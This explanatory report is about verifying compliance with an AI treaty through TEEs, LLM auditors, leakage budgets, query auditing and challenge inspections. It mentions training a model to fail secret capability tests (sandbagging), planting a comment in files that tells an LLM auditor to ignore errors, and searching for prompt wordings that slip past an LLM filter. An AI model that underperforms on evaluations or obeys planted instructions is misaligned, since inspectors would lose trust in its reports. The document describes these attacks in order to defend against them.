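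Proofs of fine-tuning are further along. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove individual updates and combine the proofs into one certificate for a whole run. It calls training a small add-on to a fixed large model the natural starting point. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the developer commits to a policy in advance, and the proof fails if the developer changes the training settings or exceeds a quota. The proof reveals the hashes, the budgets and whether the developer followed the policy. As with the compute limit, a budget the developer chose for itself could reveal its plans.

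### Plans that both sides sign

*Auditor-in-a-Box* (2026) and a companion paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (2026), describe a more flexible arrangement. An openly available language model runs in a TEE and follows a plan that both sides have signed. In the main example, an AI company wants to check a customer's conversations for misuse, so the company is the inspector and the customer is the inspected party. It works like this:

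1. The two sides write a plan that sets out the inputs, every piece of code, every prompt and the outputs. It also names the language model that will answer each prompt. Both sides sign it.
2. The TEE proves which code it is running and publishes an encryption key. The company encrypts the customer's conversations with this key before storing them, and only the TEE can decrypt them.
3. The company submits its questions. A filter compares each one with the signed policy, and the TEE never runs a question that falls outside it.
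4. The language model answers the approved questions inside the TEE.
5. A second filter scans the result for personal details and for groups that are too small. After a final comparison with the policy, the TEE releases the result to the company.

In the prototype's example, a fictional company, OpenBrain, may ask only what share of a user's conversations is about work. It learns the totals but sees none of the text. Asking about anything else would require both sides to sign a new plan.

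A plan can fix either the exact question or only the range of permitted questions. Leaving the wording open is useful when the inspector can't predict what it will need to ask, but it makes the wording a run-time parameter and relies on a language model to filter out forbidden questions. Since that model is openly available, an inspector could test thousands of wordings on its own copy until it found one that passed the filter but extracted other information. Rivals should therefore sign the exact wording and keep the filter as a second safeguard. The filter should also run before the TEE decrypts any data, so that a rejection can't reveal anything about the conversations.

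The signed plan also has to specify which data goes into each run and how often the check runs. Suppose OpenBrain runs its question on 100 conversations and gets 60 about work and 40 personal. If it then adds one conversation and gets 61 and 40, it knows the new one was about work. The example's minimum group size of three doesn't prevent this. Even if the plan limits each output to one bit, an inspector who can repeat the check on different data can collect many bits.

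This design is closer to use than the zero-knowledge scheme. The prototype runs example plans from start to finish in a real TEE, and its code is public. But the prototype isn't secure yet. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data, and a restart may erase the plans. No determined opponent has tried to break it.

### Checks the inspector keeps secret

An inspector sometimes has a good reason to hide a check. If a treaty bans models that can help people make biological weapons, a developer who knows the test questions could train a model to get them wrong. The inspector can keep the questions secret but give the inspected party a hash of them before the inspection. When the inspector later reveals the questions, the inspected party can recompute the hash and confirm that they haven't changed.

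The inspector should include a long random number in the hash. Otherwise, a developer who suspected a width check could hash the program with each of the 224 possible thresholds and see which hash matched.

The commitment proves that the inspector had chosen the check by a certain date. It doesn't prove that the check is fair, since a program with a hidden width condition can be hashed too. The inspector could also commit to 224 programs, one for each threshold, and use earlier verdicts to decide which to run next, which would still reveal the width in eight runs. To prevent this, the inspector has to commit to the order of the checks as well, or to just one check.

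The safest secret is one that can't affect a compliant party's verdict, like the random seed in the zero-knowledge scheme. Only the seed has to be secret, so everyone can read the program that uses it.

Test questions are more dangerous because the verdict depends on them. A question supposedly about biological weapons might test whether the developer trained on a particular database. The parties can publish the code that scores the answers and ask a third party to review the questions. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), auditors share their code and data with regulators but not with the developer. The audit runs in a TEE, which signs the results for a public registry. The researchers have built a prototype on Amazon's cloud.

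For a treaty, both sides would have to trust the reviewer. The reviewer wouldn't need to see the model, so the developer would risk little by accepting one. The reviewer would confirm that each question concerns the forbidden ability and that the pass mark doesn't distinguish between compliant models. The inspector could also retire some questions after each inspection and reveal them, so the developer could see whether the reviewer had missed anything.

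Joint development is better for checks that developers can't evade just by knowing how they work. For example, reading a program that counts operations doesn't help a developer cheat, so both sides can write it together and examine every line.

Auditor-in-a-Box lets each side put its own filter in front of the language model to check the data for hidden instructions, and the other side can't inspect that filter. The design would limit the filters to reading the data and sending out a few bits, but an inspector could still use a false alarm as a signal. The third party should therefore review the filters too.

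### Changing a check

Programs contain mistakes, and new processors or training methods can make an old check unusable, so the parties need a way to change the agreed checks. Under START I, the treaty that New START replaced, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission changed the rules on neutron detectors by replacing the subparagraph that described them. A later agreement let the inspected side take detectors partly apart to examine them. In June 2005, the commission signed another agreement on replacing the detectors, according to Scoop's *JCIC-XXVII* (2005).

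An AI treaty could use a similar procedure, with New START's three levels of approval:

1. The side that wants a change submits the exact lines it would replace and gives its reasons.
2. If the change shouldn't affect any verdict, technical teams from both sides can approve it. They first run the old and new versions on the same invented logs and confirm that the verdicts match.
3. If the change corrects a program that didn't follow the agreed formula, the two governments have to approve it as well, because some verdicts will differ.
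4. If the change affects the property, the threshold, the sampling rule, the outputs or the frequency, it goes to a joint commission. Reviewers then repeat the same-verdict test.
5. Both sides sign the new version. It applies only to training runs that begin afterwards.

The last step matters most when a threshold changes. Suppose the parties lower the cap from 10^24 to 8 × 10^23 operations and apply the new check to old runs. A run that passed the first check and fails the second must have used between 8 × 10^23 and 10^24 operations. Inspectors could not have learned this from either verdict alone, and the run was legal when the developer carried it out.

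An inspector who could propose a change to the checks after every verdict would be able to question adaptively, though slowly. The commission could instead consider all proposed changes together once a year.

Urgent corrections can't wait that long. If a program has a serious error, either side should be able to ask the commission to suspend it, but neither should be able to run a replacement without the other's agreement. A dishonest developer could use this rule to stall, by reporting an error just before an inspection or refusing to sign a correction that would expose its violations. A deadline of perhaps 30 days for agreeing on a correction would limit the delay. If the parties still disagreed, the inspector could record the dispute and treat the run as unverified. The developer would then lose the benefit of a pass without having to accept a check it hadn't reviewed.

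### A model clause

The following clause is for a treaty whose only rule is the cap of 10^24 operations.

> 1. The check determines whether a declared training run used more than 10^24 operations, counted by the formula in Annex A.

This line fixes the property and the threshold. Annex A would contain the sum of 2 × rows × inner × columns over all matrix multiplications in the log. A vaguer phrase, such as "complied with the limits on compute", would let an inspector argue for extra conditions later.

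> 2. The evaluation environment runs only the program whose hash appears in Annex B. The hash covers the source code, the compiled program and every constant and setting. The program must finish running on every log that follows the agreed format.

Annex B would also contain the source code, so that reviewers could compare it with the formula. Including the settings prevents the inspector from changing a threshold at launch. The final sentence requires a proof that no permitted width, depth or number of experts can make the program crash or run forever.

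> 3. The inspector supplies the run's number in the joint register and nothing else.

The number is the only parameter the inspector supplies at run time. The program uses it to look up the log's hash, which both sides already hold. If the inspector could also specify the first and last steps to count, it could measure the compute used in any part of the run.

> 4. The program counts every step. It tests whether records are genuine at positions derived from two random seeds. Each party supplies one seed and commits to it before training.

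Only the test of whether records are genuine uses a sample, because it takes more work than counting. Each side supplies a seed, so neither can choose which positions are sampled, and the developer can't predict them while the inspector's seed is secret. The run fails if the developer refuses to reveal its seed. If the inspector refuses, the developer no longer has to prove those records are genuine.

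> 5. The environment releases PASS or FAIL and no other output. If the program stops without a verdict, the environment releases FAIL.

Cankaya also wants the evaluation environment to release information only in a pre-agreed format. Here the format allows only two values, with no explanation or confidence score. The second sentence would be dangerous if a wide model could crash the program, but line 2 prevents this, so only a hardware fault should cause a false FAIL.

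> 6. The check runs once for each declared run, within 30 days of the run's end. After a FAIL, the inspected party may request one repeat with the same program and log.

Running the check only after training prevents the inspector from tracking the developer's progress week by week. The repeat check is for hardware faults, and only the inspected party may request it. Because the count has no random error, repeating it reveals nothing new about the total.

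> 7. Any change requires both parties' signatures and applies only to runs that begin after the second signature.

This line also protects the inspector, because a developer that had gone over the cap could otherwise press for a looser formula before its run was inspected.

> 8. No other program may read the log for the purposes of this treaty.

Without this line, the inspector could follow the first seven lines and still ask to run a second program on the same log. For a treaty with several rules, this line would need to list one program per rule, and reviewers would have to apply the same-verdict test to all the verdicts together.

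## How to handle questions nobody foresaw

The model clause allows only one program to read a training log, so a developer can design a run to pass that program's check. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^23 operations, declares the run finished, and then starts a second run from the resulting weights with another 9 × 10^23. Both logs would pass, although the final model took almost twice the permitted compute. An inspector who suspected this would need to check whether the second run started from the first run's weights, but the closed list doesn't include that check.

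A new training method can have the same effect even if nobody intends to cheat. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and then learns from those that scored well. Making the attempts can take more compute than learning from them. If the negotiators wrote their formula when developers did little reinforcement learning, the log might cover only the steps that change the weights, and the check would miss most of the compute.

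### New programs for old records

Cankaya argues that coarse totals, such as the number of training operations, are too little evidence for checking most of the rules that rival states might want. The network taps in the MIRI design therefore capture enough data to identify every pass through a model, so that inspectors can later write programs for new questions and run them on old records. A developer may find a way around any one test, but if inspectors can recheck the records with newer software, the developer also has to evade tests written later.

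Suppose inspectors have a one-in-five chance each year of writing a program that exposes a particular trick. The chance that they expose it within five years is 67 per cent. A government that badly wants to avoid getting caught might not take that risk, even if it knew that this year's programs would miss the trick. The threat of later exposure deters cheating only if the developer has to keep the underlying data for all five years, or be able to reproduce it, because inspectors can't analyse a hash. A new program also can't find work that never crossed a monitored cable.

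A new program can screen old records without violating the model clause if it tests the old rule more thoroughly. The clause applies a changed check only to later runs, so that a lower cap can't expose runs that were legal at the time. The program could, for example, compare each run's starting weights with the final weights of earlier runs, add up the operations along the chain, and compare the sum with 10^24. It would expose the split run, and every developer who had obeyed the cap would still pass. This assumes that the treaty already counted such a chain as one run. If it didn't, splitting the run was legal, and the new program would test for more than the old rule prohibited.

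Cankaya would limit new programs the same way as any others, with code that both sides sign, clusters that must agree and minimal output. However, when a program finds a violation, the environment may output the hashes of the suspicious records, and the choice of records can leak information. Flagging one record in a sample of 1,000 can convey almost 10 bits. A program designed to leak secrets could flag record 24 if the model's width was 7,168, record 25 if it was 7,296, and so on, so a single false alarm would reveal the exact width. The environment should therefore report to the inspector only that the sample failed, and give the hashes to the inspected party alone until a joint team has confirmed the alarm.

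Deliberate faults need a similar correction. A dishonest cluster can give a wrong result on purpose, which stops the environment from releasing a verdict. Cankaya counts this as one bit per fault and suggests that the parties agree on a maximum rate. But if the cluster can choose which of 1,000 checks to spoil, five faults can convey about 43 bits, more than enough to describe an architecture. Cankaya leaves open how much leakage from failures and retries the parties should accept.

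### Asking a language model

Writing a program for every suspicion takes time, and some questions are hard to express in code. With Agentic Witnessing, Rowstron proposes a way to ask them in ordinary language, using three software agents. The inspected party's agent holds the private files and can list, search or read them out on request. The auditor, a language model with some supporting code, runs in a TEE and is the only agent that both sides trust. The inspector's agent stays outside, breaks a broad question into simple ones, and chooses each in the light of earlier answers. An audit works like this:

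1. The inspected party hashes every file and signs the list of hashes, so it can't swap files during the audit.
2. It issues a ticket that limits the session, for example to 40 questions and 50 file requests per question.
3. The inspector's agent sends a question, and the auditor requests files until it can answer.
4. A filter written in ordinary code lets the answer out only if it is "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".
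5. The auditor and the inspected party both sign a running hash that covers every request and every file.
6. At the end, the auditor writes out its reasoning and encrypts it so that only the inspected party can read it. The inspected party can reveal it later if there is a dispute.

Forty answers of up to two bits each give the limit of 80 bits per session.

The developer can also try to cheat by planting a comment in a file that tells the auditor to ignore errors. The scheme can't prevent this. But the developer has to plant the comment before the audit begins, and both sides sign a record that includes it, so a later investigation could prove what happened.

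Rowstron tested the scheme on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. The inspector's agent received a paper and five broad questions, and used the auditor's answers to reach a verdict on each question. In a second round, the agent received the wrong paper, chosen at random from the same set.

| Question | Verdicts with the right paper | Verdicts with a wrong paper | Verdicts that changed |
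|---|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement the paper? | 18 yes, 2 partly, 1 no | 21 no | 20 |
| Is there good evidence that the code produced the paper's results? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no | 19 |
| Is the code complete and tested? | 17 yes, 4 no | 15 yes, 6 no | 6 |
| Is it production quality or a prototype? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 7 production, 14 prototype | 4 |
| Is the cryptography correct? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 7 yes, 9 no, 5 not applicable | 8 |

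The system never mistook a wrong paper for the right one. When Rowstron looked into the five unexpected verdicts on right papers, they seemed correct. The system also found that the code for Rowstron's own project didn't yet limit the number of questions, though an early draft of the paper described such a limit.

The other three questions gave less reliable results. They don't mention the paper, so swapping it should not have affected the verdicts, but 18 of the 63 (29 per cent) changed. Rowstron believes these were mostly borderline cases. Under a treaty, a borderline developer might pass one week and fail the next without having changed anything.

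Rowstron also gave a coding tool, Gemini CLI, full access to the code. Its answers matched every verdict on the first two questions but differed from 11 of the other 63. In one case, the system had judged a codebase complete, but the tool reported that its source files were empty shells. The cross-check is weak because the tool used the same language model as the auditor and could see the verdicts it was judging.

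None of these tests shows that the scheme keeps secrets. The processor had no suitable TEE, so Rowstron emulated one. The auditor sent what it read to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview over the internet, which no developer guarding its code from a rival state would allow. A smaller model could run inside the TEE, but the evaluation didn't include one. When Rowstron had the system audit its own code, one question was whether anyone had tried to extract information through it. The verdict was that someone had made a low-quality attempt. The claim that a session leaks at most 80 bits therefore rests on arithmetic, not on resistance to a serious attack.

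Honest audits also need most of this allowance. The 21 audits with the right paper took 23 to 54 questions, with an average of 38. A limit of 40 for the whole audit would have stopped seven of them before they finished.

### What 80 bits can carry

A session's 80 bits are too few to reveal a model's weights but easily enough to reveal its architecture. Suppose the auditor agreed to answer "true" for the first quarter of the possible configurations, "false" for the second, "unsure" for the third and "error" for the last. Each question could then cut the remaining configurations to a quarter, so eight questions would identify any of the 57,600 configurations in the earlier example (4^8 = 65,536). The inspector would have 32 questions left for the data mix and the training method.

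The limit also applies to only one session. An inspector with weekly sessions could receive up to 4,160 bits a year, and four sessions are enough to reveal a 256-bit encryption key. Merging "unsure" and "error" into "false" would halve the bits per session, but the inspector could still learn the architecture in one session.

Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Only Disclosure*, keep a running account of leaked information in a different setting. A small model on a user's computer answers questions about a private document with help from a larger model in the cloud. For each word of the answer, a ledger deducts from a budget according to how much the document influenced that word. When the budget runs out, the document stops influencing the answer. Deductions add up across answers about the same document, so Yuan and colleagues recommend one ledger per document. An AI treaty would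 likewise need one budget per model, covering every session, program and inspector.

They also calculated what a budget guarantees for a short secret. A random six-digit code contains about 20 bits. A budget of 23 bits guarantees nothing, although none of 48 attempts to extract the code made it appear in an answer. A budget of 5.8 bits still allows the cloud provider up to a 34 per cent chance of guessing the code. To guarantee a chance of less than one in a thousand, the budget would have to be under 0.01 bits. These guarantees are weak because the budget limits only the average amount revealed, so a system could stay within it by usually revealing nothing and occasionally revealing everything.

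The figures are better for pass-or-fail checks that contain no random error. If all 57,600 configurations are equally likely, an inspector who has received n verdicts has at most a 2^n / 57,600 chance of guessing the right one. After nine verdicts, this chance is still below 1 per cent. But nine verdicts are enough to find the exact width, so reviewers have to apply the same-verdict test to every new question. The budget limits the damage if they misjudge one.

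### Why the precision of answers matters

Some unforeseen questions call for a number, such as the share of the training data that came from a banned source. Limiting how many of these questions an inspector may ask is not enough, as *AuditLock* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) showed for statistical offices. Such an office may publish an artificial version of a confidential file and let outsiders check their analyses against the real one. Opoku and Banahene assume that an analyst knows which 400 people are in the real file and wants to learn a yes-or-no fact about each, such as whether they have a certain illness.

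The analyst counts each "yes" as +1 and each "no" as −1, multiplies each person's value by a randomly chosen +1 or −1, and asks for the average. The analyst knows the multipliers, so each average gives an equation with 400 unknowns. One average looks harmless because it mixes all 400 people together, but 400 such averages are almost always enough to solve for every person's answer.

In simulations, the analyst got 64 per cent of the facts right after 40 questions, compared with 50 per cent from guessing, and 84 per cent after 200. The analyst got every fact right in half the simulations after 360 questions, and in all of them after 400. A better method, which also takes into account that every value lies between −1 and +1, needed 240 questions to get every fact right in every simulation.

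Rounding the answers makes the attack harder only if the rounding is coarse. With answers rounded to steps of 0.015, the better method needed about 280 questions. With steps of 0.05, it almost never recovered the whole file, even after 480. An unrounded answer carries about 5.4 bits, and one rounded to steps of 0.05 carries about two. Opoku and Banahene conclude that the attack's success depends on the precision of the answers multiplied by their number. Even the coarse answers may not be safe, since 480 of them could carry more than the 400 bits the analyst needs, and a cleverer method might recover the file.

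A treaty should therefore set its budget in bits, so that a question with more possible answers uses more of the budget. The table shows the most information that the answers to 40 questions could reveal.

| Form of answer | Bits per answer | Bits from 40 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 | 40 |
| True, false, unsure or error | 2 | 80 |
| Whole number from 0 to 100 | 6.7 | 266 |
| Percentage with two decimal places | 13.3 | 532 |

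An inspector who wants to know the share of banned data could instead ask whether it is above the legal limit, because a yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

Rowstron suggests letting the inspected party approve each question before the auditor answers it. This would stop many unfair questions, but refusals can reveal secrets, just as objections in a code review can.

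Database researchers have studied an exact version of this problem. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* includes an example by Kobbi Nissim in which a database holds three secret numbers and refuses any question whose answer would reveal one of them. A user asks for the sum and learns that it is 15, then asks for the largest number, and the database refuses. If the largest number were more than 5, the answer wouldn't reveal which of the three it was or what the other two were. The answer would reveal a secret only if all three numbers were 5, so the user can infer from the refusal that they are.

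A refusal can also leak information when combined with a later answer. Suppose the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the database refuses any question that would let the user locate one of them to within 1. The user asks for the sum of the first two and gets a refusal, so both must be very close to 0 or both very close to 100. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third and gets 50. The second number therefore can't be close to 100, so the first two are between 0 and 1, and the third is between 49 and 50.

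The remedy proposed in *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) is to decide whether to refuse without looking at the secret. The decision may depend only on the questions so far and the answers already given. The person asking also knows these and could have predicted the refusal, so it provides no new information. In the first example, anyone who knows that the sum is 15 can see that the numbers might all be 5, in which case naming the largest would reveal all three. The database therefore refuses to name the largest number even if the numbers are 1, 4 and 10 and an answer would have been safe.

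An AI treaty could use the same method for questions about width. Suppose the parties agree that the inspector must always be left with at least 50 of the 225 possible widths. The inspector asks whether the width is at most 6,144, which is true of 17 candidates. If the developer checks its model's width before deciding whether to answer, it will refuse when the width is 5,120, because a pass would leave only those 17. When the width is 7,168, it will answer "fail", which leaves 208. The inspector can therefore infer from a refusal that the width is at most 6,144.

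Under the remedy, every developer refuses this question, because one of the possible verdicts would leave too few candidates. The inspector may still ask whether the width is at most 18,432, since either verdict leaves more than 100. If the model passes, the inspector may ask about 11,264, which leaves 57 or 56 candidates. After that, every useful threshold could leave fewer than 50, so the developer refuses them all and the search ends.

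Counting candidates works only if they are about equally likely. Mardziel, Magill and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies using Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, instead use a program that estimates how likely the person asking considers each possible secret and updates the estimate after every answer. It refuses any question that could push the person's knowledge above an agreed threshold.

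Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has 128 experts, 40 per cent that it has 256, 30 per cent that it has 384 and 20 per cent that it has 512. The parties have agreed that the inspector may never become more than 70 per cent sure of the number.

- The inspector asks whether the model has at most 256 experts. If it does, the probability of 256 rises to 0.4 / 0.5 = 80 per cent, so the program refuses.
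- The inspector asks whether the number is either 256 or 384. If it is, the probability of 256 rises to 0.4 / 0.7 = 57 per cent. If it isn't, the probability of 512 rises to 0.2 / 0.3 = 67 per cent. Both are below 70 per cent, so the program answers.

Each question leaves two candidates whatever the verdict, so a rule that only counted candidates would treat both questions the same. The program refuses the first question even if the model has 512 experts and the true verdict would have been safe, so the refusal doesn't depend on the secret.

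This method needs a good estimate of what the inspector already believes. If the inspector has a source inside the company, the program may allow a question that pushes the inspector's real certainty well above 70 per cent. The parties could reduce this risk by running the calculation for several plausible sets of beliefs and refusing any question that would break the limit under at least one of them. *Dynamically Enforcing Knowledge-based Security Policies* describes an extension of the method to calculations in which parties who distrust each other each supply secret data. A treaty would need this extension if the inspector's test questions were also secret.

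Both remedies require knowing which verdict every possible model would get. This is easy for a threshold on width, but nobody can calculate it for a question that a language model answers after reading thousands of files. For those questions, the parties can only review the wording and count each answer as leaking the full two bits, or one bit if they allow only pass and fail.

### Letting people look

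A rule that bars a question for every model also protects a developer who has broken the treaty. If the question is important enough, the parties can let a person examine the confidential records and report only a conclusion.

One option is an embedded auditor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has already had a tester work inside Anthropic. A proposal that builds on this would give an independent auditor access to a company's data and part of its code. The auditor would work out which questions matter and turn each one into a small program that both sides agree on. A program might test whether the company had trained on certain personal data or was training a model on the model's own written reasoning. The program would run in a sealed environment and report perhaps one bit a week.

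The auditor would return periodically to confirm that the programs still read the company's real training systems and to look for new questions. These visits are necessary because a program can show that one system contains no forbidden data, but not that the company has no second system. An auditor who has seen the whole operation might notice one.

The weekly verdicts are easy to limit, but an auditor who opens a model's configuration file learns the architecture at once and can't be made to forget it. A company may accept this from a nonprofit in its own country that has signed a confidentiality agreement. Rival states probably wouldn't, since each would expect the other's auditor to report back to its government. An auditor from a third country would be more acceptable, but both governments would have a strong reason to recruit that person as a spy.

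The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a procedure designed for states that distrust each other. A member that suspects another of a violation may request a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory, declared or not. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can block the request within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members vote that it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Otherwise the inspected state must accept the inspection. International inspectors carry it out, and the requesting state may send at most an observer. If the request turns out to be abusive, the council considers whether the requesting state should pay some of the cost.

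The inspected state can protect unrelated secrets through *managed access*. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict sample analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the convention or their breakdown products. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings to enter. As under the test-ban treaty, it then has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way.

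An AI treaty could handle unforeseen questions in much the same way. The state that suspects the split run would describe its suspicion, and a neutral technical team would write the program that links runs by their weights. The developer could withhold files that the program didn't need. If it withheld something relevant, it would have to prove the same point another way, for example with a zero-knowledge proof that the second run's starting weights were random.

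Delay would do less harm under an AI treaty than in a chemical inspection. A state may keep chemical inspectors outside a site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, which gives a cheating state time to remove evidence. Under an AI treaty, the inspector would already hold hashes of the records, so the developer couldn't alter them unnoticed, and the parties could spend weeks reviewing a new program.

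There is little evidence of how well challenge inspections work. The organisation that runs the convention has rehearsed them, but by 2025 no member had requested a real one. Governments may fear that an inspection would find nothing and embarrass them, or that the other side would respond with a request of its own. An AI version might be easier to use because no foreign inspectors would have to enter a military site. But a state would need a specific suspicion to request an inspection, while an embedded auditor could discover problems that nobody outside had thought of. An embedded auditor is probably the better choice for a regulator and the companies in its own country, but rival states would do better with the challenge procedure.

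The model clause could allow for such challenges with two more lines, which would be the only exceptions to its ban on other programs.

> 9. A party that suspects a violation may ask the joint commission to approve one further program for named runs. The program tests only the rule in force when those runs began. A technical team that neither party controls writes the program, and both parties have 60 days to review it.

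The commission should decide using only the text of the program and the treaty. It shouldn't ask the developer what the verdict would be, or let the developer veto the program without giving a reason that applies to every compliant model. That way, its refusals reveal nothing about the particular model.

> 10. The environment releases one PASS or FAIL for all the named runs together. Each party may make two requests a year.

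The inspector would then receive at most two extra bits a year. At that rate, a dishonest inspector would need four years to find a model's width, even if all of their unfair programs got past review. By then, the developer would probably have replaced the model.

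## How to notice and answer probing once inspections run

Review before an inspection will miss some unfair checks, and a fair check can still produce information that the inspector wants for reasons other than compliance. Both problems arose when United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s.

### Inspection and espionage in Iraq

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) began work in 1991, after the Gulf War. It had to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. National governments lent and paid for almost all of its staff, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned* by UNMOVIC, the body that later replaced UNSCOM.

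In 1996 UNSCOM's chairman approved using radio scanners to find out how Iraq was hiding weapons. Inspectors carried the scanners, and analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States decoded the recordings. In March 1998 the United States took over the operation. It installed automatic equipment, gave UNSCOM the intercepts it considered relevant and kept the rest. American officials confirmed this in January 1999, according to a Washington Post article that Klevnas reproduces in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* Until then, they had denied using the intelligence for American purposes.

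The officials' plausible explanation was that the Iraqi units that hid weapons also guarded President Saddam Hussein and used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs, so anyone listening for messages about the weapons would also hear messages about his security. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that officials called this extra information a byproduct. Newspapers alleged that the information had helped the United States choose targets for air strikes in December 1998.

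A more serious allegation followed in March 1999. The Washington Post reported that American technicians who installed video links for UNSCOM had hidden antennas in the equipment to eavesdrop on Iraqi commanders. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, points out that this operation, unlike the scanners, had nothing to do with banned weapons and that UNSCOM reportedly didn't know about it. The White House acknowledged gathering intelligence but would not say whether it had kept UNSCOM in the dark, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

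Iraq had already banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the inspectors left shortly before the December air strikes, so the spying reports did not end the inspections. But according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. Its chairman soon announced he would not seek another term, and the Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999. Inspectors returned only in 2002, and UNMOVIC writes that Iraq worked on banned missiles while they were away. The spying reports contributed to this gap, but so did the Security Council's division over sanctions.

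A United Nations panel recommended hiring inspectors directly and accepting intelligence from governments without giving any back, a relationship it said should be "one-way only" (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*). The Institute for Science and International Security objected that inspectors who found suspicious equipment needed to ask the supplier's government about it, which meant sharing what they had found.

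If a government does the inspecting itself, an AI treaty can't keep the verdicts from it. The treaty could instead send them to a joint office with its own staff, which would tell the governments only whether each run complied. The office would also need to see how the inspector had chosen its questions. In Iraq, the automatic equipment monitored only the frequencies that interested the American National Security Agency. These frequencies were in effect run-time parameters, and UNSCOM couldn't tell whether it was receiving everything relevant.

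### What to record

For each check, the parties should record:

- the hash of the program, and the model and records it examined
- every run-time parameter and who supplied it
- the inspector's reason for the check, written before the verdict
- the verdict or fault
- any objection, refusal or appeal, with its grounds and outcome.

Asking an inspector for the reason for each check beforehand prevents them from inventing one after someone complains. The parties should also combine the log entries for each model across all sessions, sites and inspectors. If copies of a model run in four data centres, two width checks at each may look harmless, but the eight together can reveal the model's exact width.

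In Agentic Witnessing, the auditor keeps no memory between sessions, so that an attack in one session can't affect the next. This also means that it can't notice a search spread over several sessions, and only the records can reveal one. Rowstron's running hash makes them hard to alter, because each new value includes the previous one:

H(i) = hash(H(i − 1), q(i), a(i)),

where q(i) is the auditor's request for data and a(i) is the reply. Changing or deleting an entry would change every later hash. The inspector signs each question and its number, so it can't deny having asked. The inspected party signs each verdict to confirm what evidence it showed, and keeps the full record in a private "evidence locker" in case of a dispute. For a treaty, each session should start from the final hash of the previous one, so that nobody can leave out a whole session.

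The Auditor-in-a-Box design adds a public ledger of appeals. If its language model wrongly reports a violation, the accused party can supply missing context or suggest another question that would clear it. The model then judges the appeal inside the sealed environment. A dishonest party might keep adjusting its evidence until the model accepted it, so the ledger records every appeal and rejection. For a successful appeal, it adds a few words such as "Corrected a misspelled name." Repeated attempts to cheat therefore show up as a long list of rejections, rather than the occasional correction expected of an honest party.

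The ledger can also help reveal probing by an inspector. Many rejected questions suggest that the inspector is trying out wordings, and many alarms that fail on appeal suggest that it is using false alarms as signals. But the ledger is also an extra output, so a note such as "Allowed for unusually wide model" would reveal what the appeal was supposed to protect. A treaty should replace these notes with numbered reasons from a fixed list and count each appeal towards the query budget.

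### Two logs compared

Suppose a badly drafted treaty lets the inspector choose the threshold for a compute check. A developer's run used 6 × 10^23 operations, and the inspector knows only that the total is between 10^23 and 10^24. The table shows two possible logs, in units of 10^23 operations.

| Check | Log A: threshold and verdict | Log B: threshold and verdict | Range left in log B |
|---|---|---|---|
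| 1 | 10, pass | 3.16, fail | 3.16 to 10 |
| 2 | 10, pass | 5.62, fail | 5.62 to 10 |
| 3 | 10, pass | 7.50, pass | 5.62 to 7.50 |
| 4 | 10, pass | 6.49, pass | 5.62 to 6.49 |
| 5 | 10, pass | 6.04, pass | 5.62 to 6.04 |
| 6 | 10, pass | 5.83, fail | 5.83 to 6.04 |

A reviewer can check whether each new threshold in a log falls inside the range that the earlier verdicts left open. In log A it never does, because the threshold is always the treaty's cap. Every compliant run would pass, so six checks reveal no more than one would. In log B every threshold falls in the middle of the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, so the inspector has gained six bits and knows the total to within 4 per cent.

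A careful inspector would disguise the search, and could do so by placing each threshold a third of the way along the range instead of in the middle, which still yields 0.92 bits per check on average. The inspector could also hide the search among dozens of routine checks. A reviewer looking for repeated halving might miss both tricks, and might also miss checks on the binary digits of a width.

Measuring what the whole inspection log reveals is more reliable. The reviewer makes up logs for many compliant models, such as the 57,600 configurations from the earlier example, and runs every recorded program on all of them. The reviewer then crosses out each configuration that gets a different verdict than the real model did on any program. Fair checks leave all 57,600. If only 900 remain, the inspector has gained six bits of information, regardless of the order of its questions. Both sides already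 know the verdicts, so the calculation reveals nothing new to either. Like any test on made-up logs, it misses leaks of facts that are the same in every made-up log.

### Deliberate faults

A log can also show faults that the inspector's questions don't explain. Some may be deliberate, since the inspector's device can send a signal by making the clusters disagree. Cankaya, who takes the idea from the cryptographers Yen and Joye, proposes limiting such faults and counting each as one bit, but doesn't suggest how many to allow.

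Suppose the environment runs 1,000 checks a year and honest hardware spoils one check in 1,000. The parties can expect one fault a year on average, with more in some years. The table compares three allowances, and its last column assumes that a dishonest device can choose which checks to spoil.

| Faults allowed per year | Chance that honest hardware exceeds this | Leak at one bit per fault | Most the faults could reveal |
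|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 2 bits | 19 bits |
| 3 | 1.9% | 3 bits | 27 bits |
| 4 | 0.4% | 4 bits | 35 bits |

Identifying one of the 57,600 configurations takes 15.8 bits, and even two faults could reveal that much. An allowance strict enough to prevent this would often lead to false accusations.

The parties can do better by hiding ordinary faults from the inspector. If the clusters disagree, the environment can repeat the check up to twice and report a fault only if all three attempts fail. Random faults would cause three failures in a row about once in a million years, so the parties could investigate every reported fault. The inspected party would still see the failed attempts and could look for a pattern.

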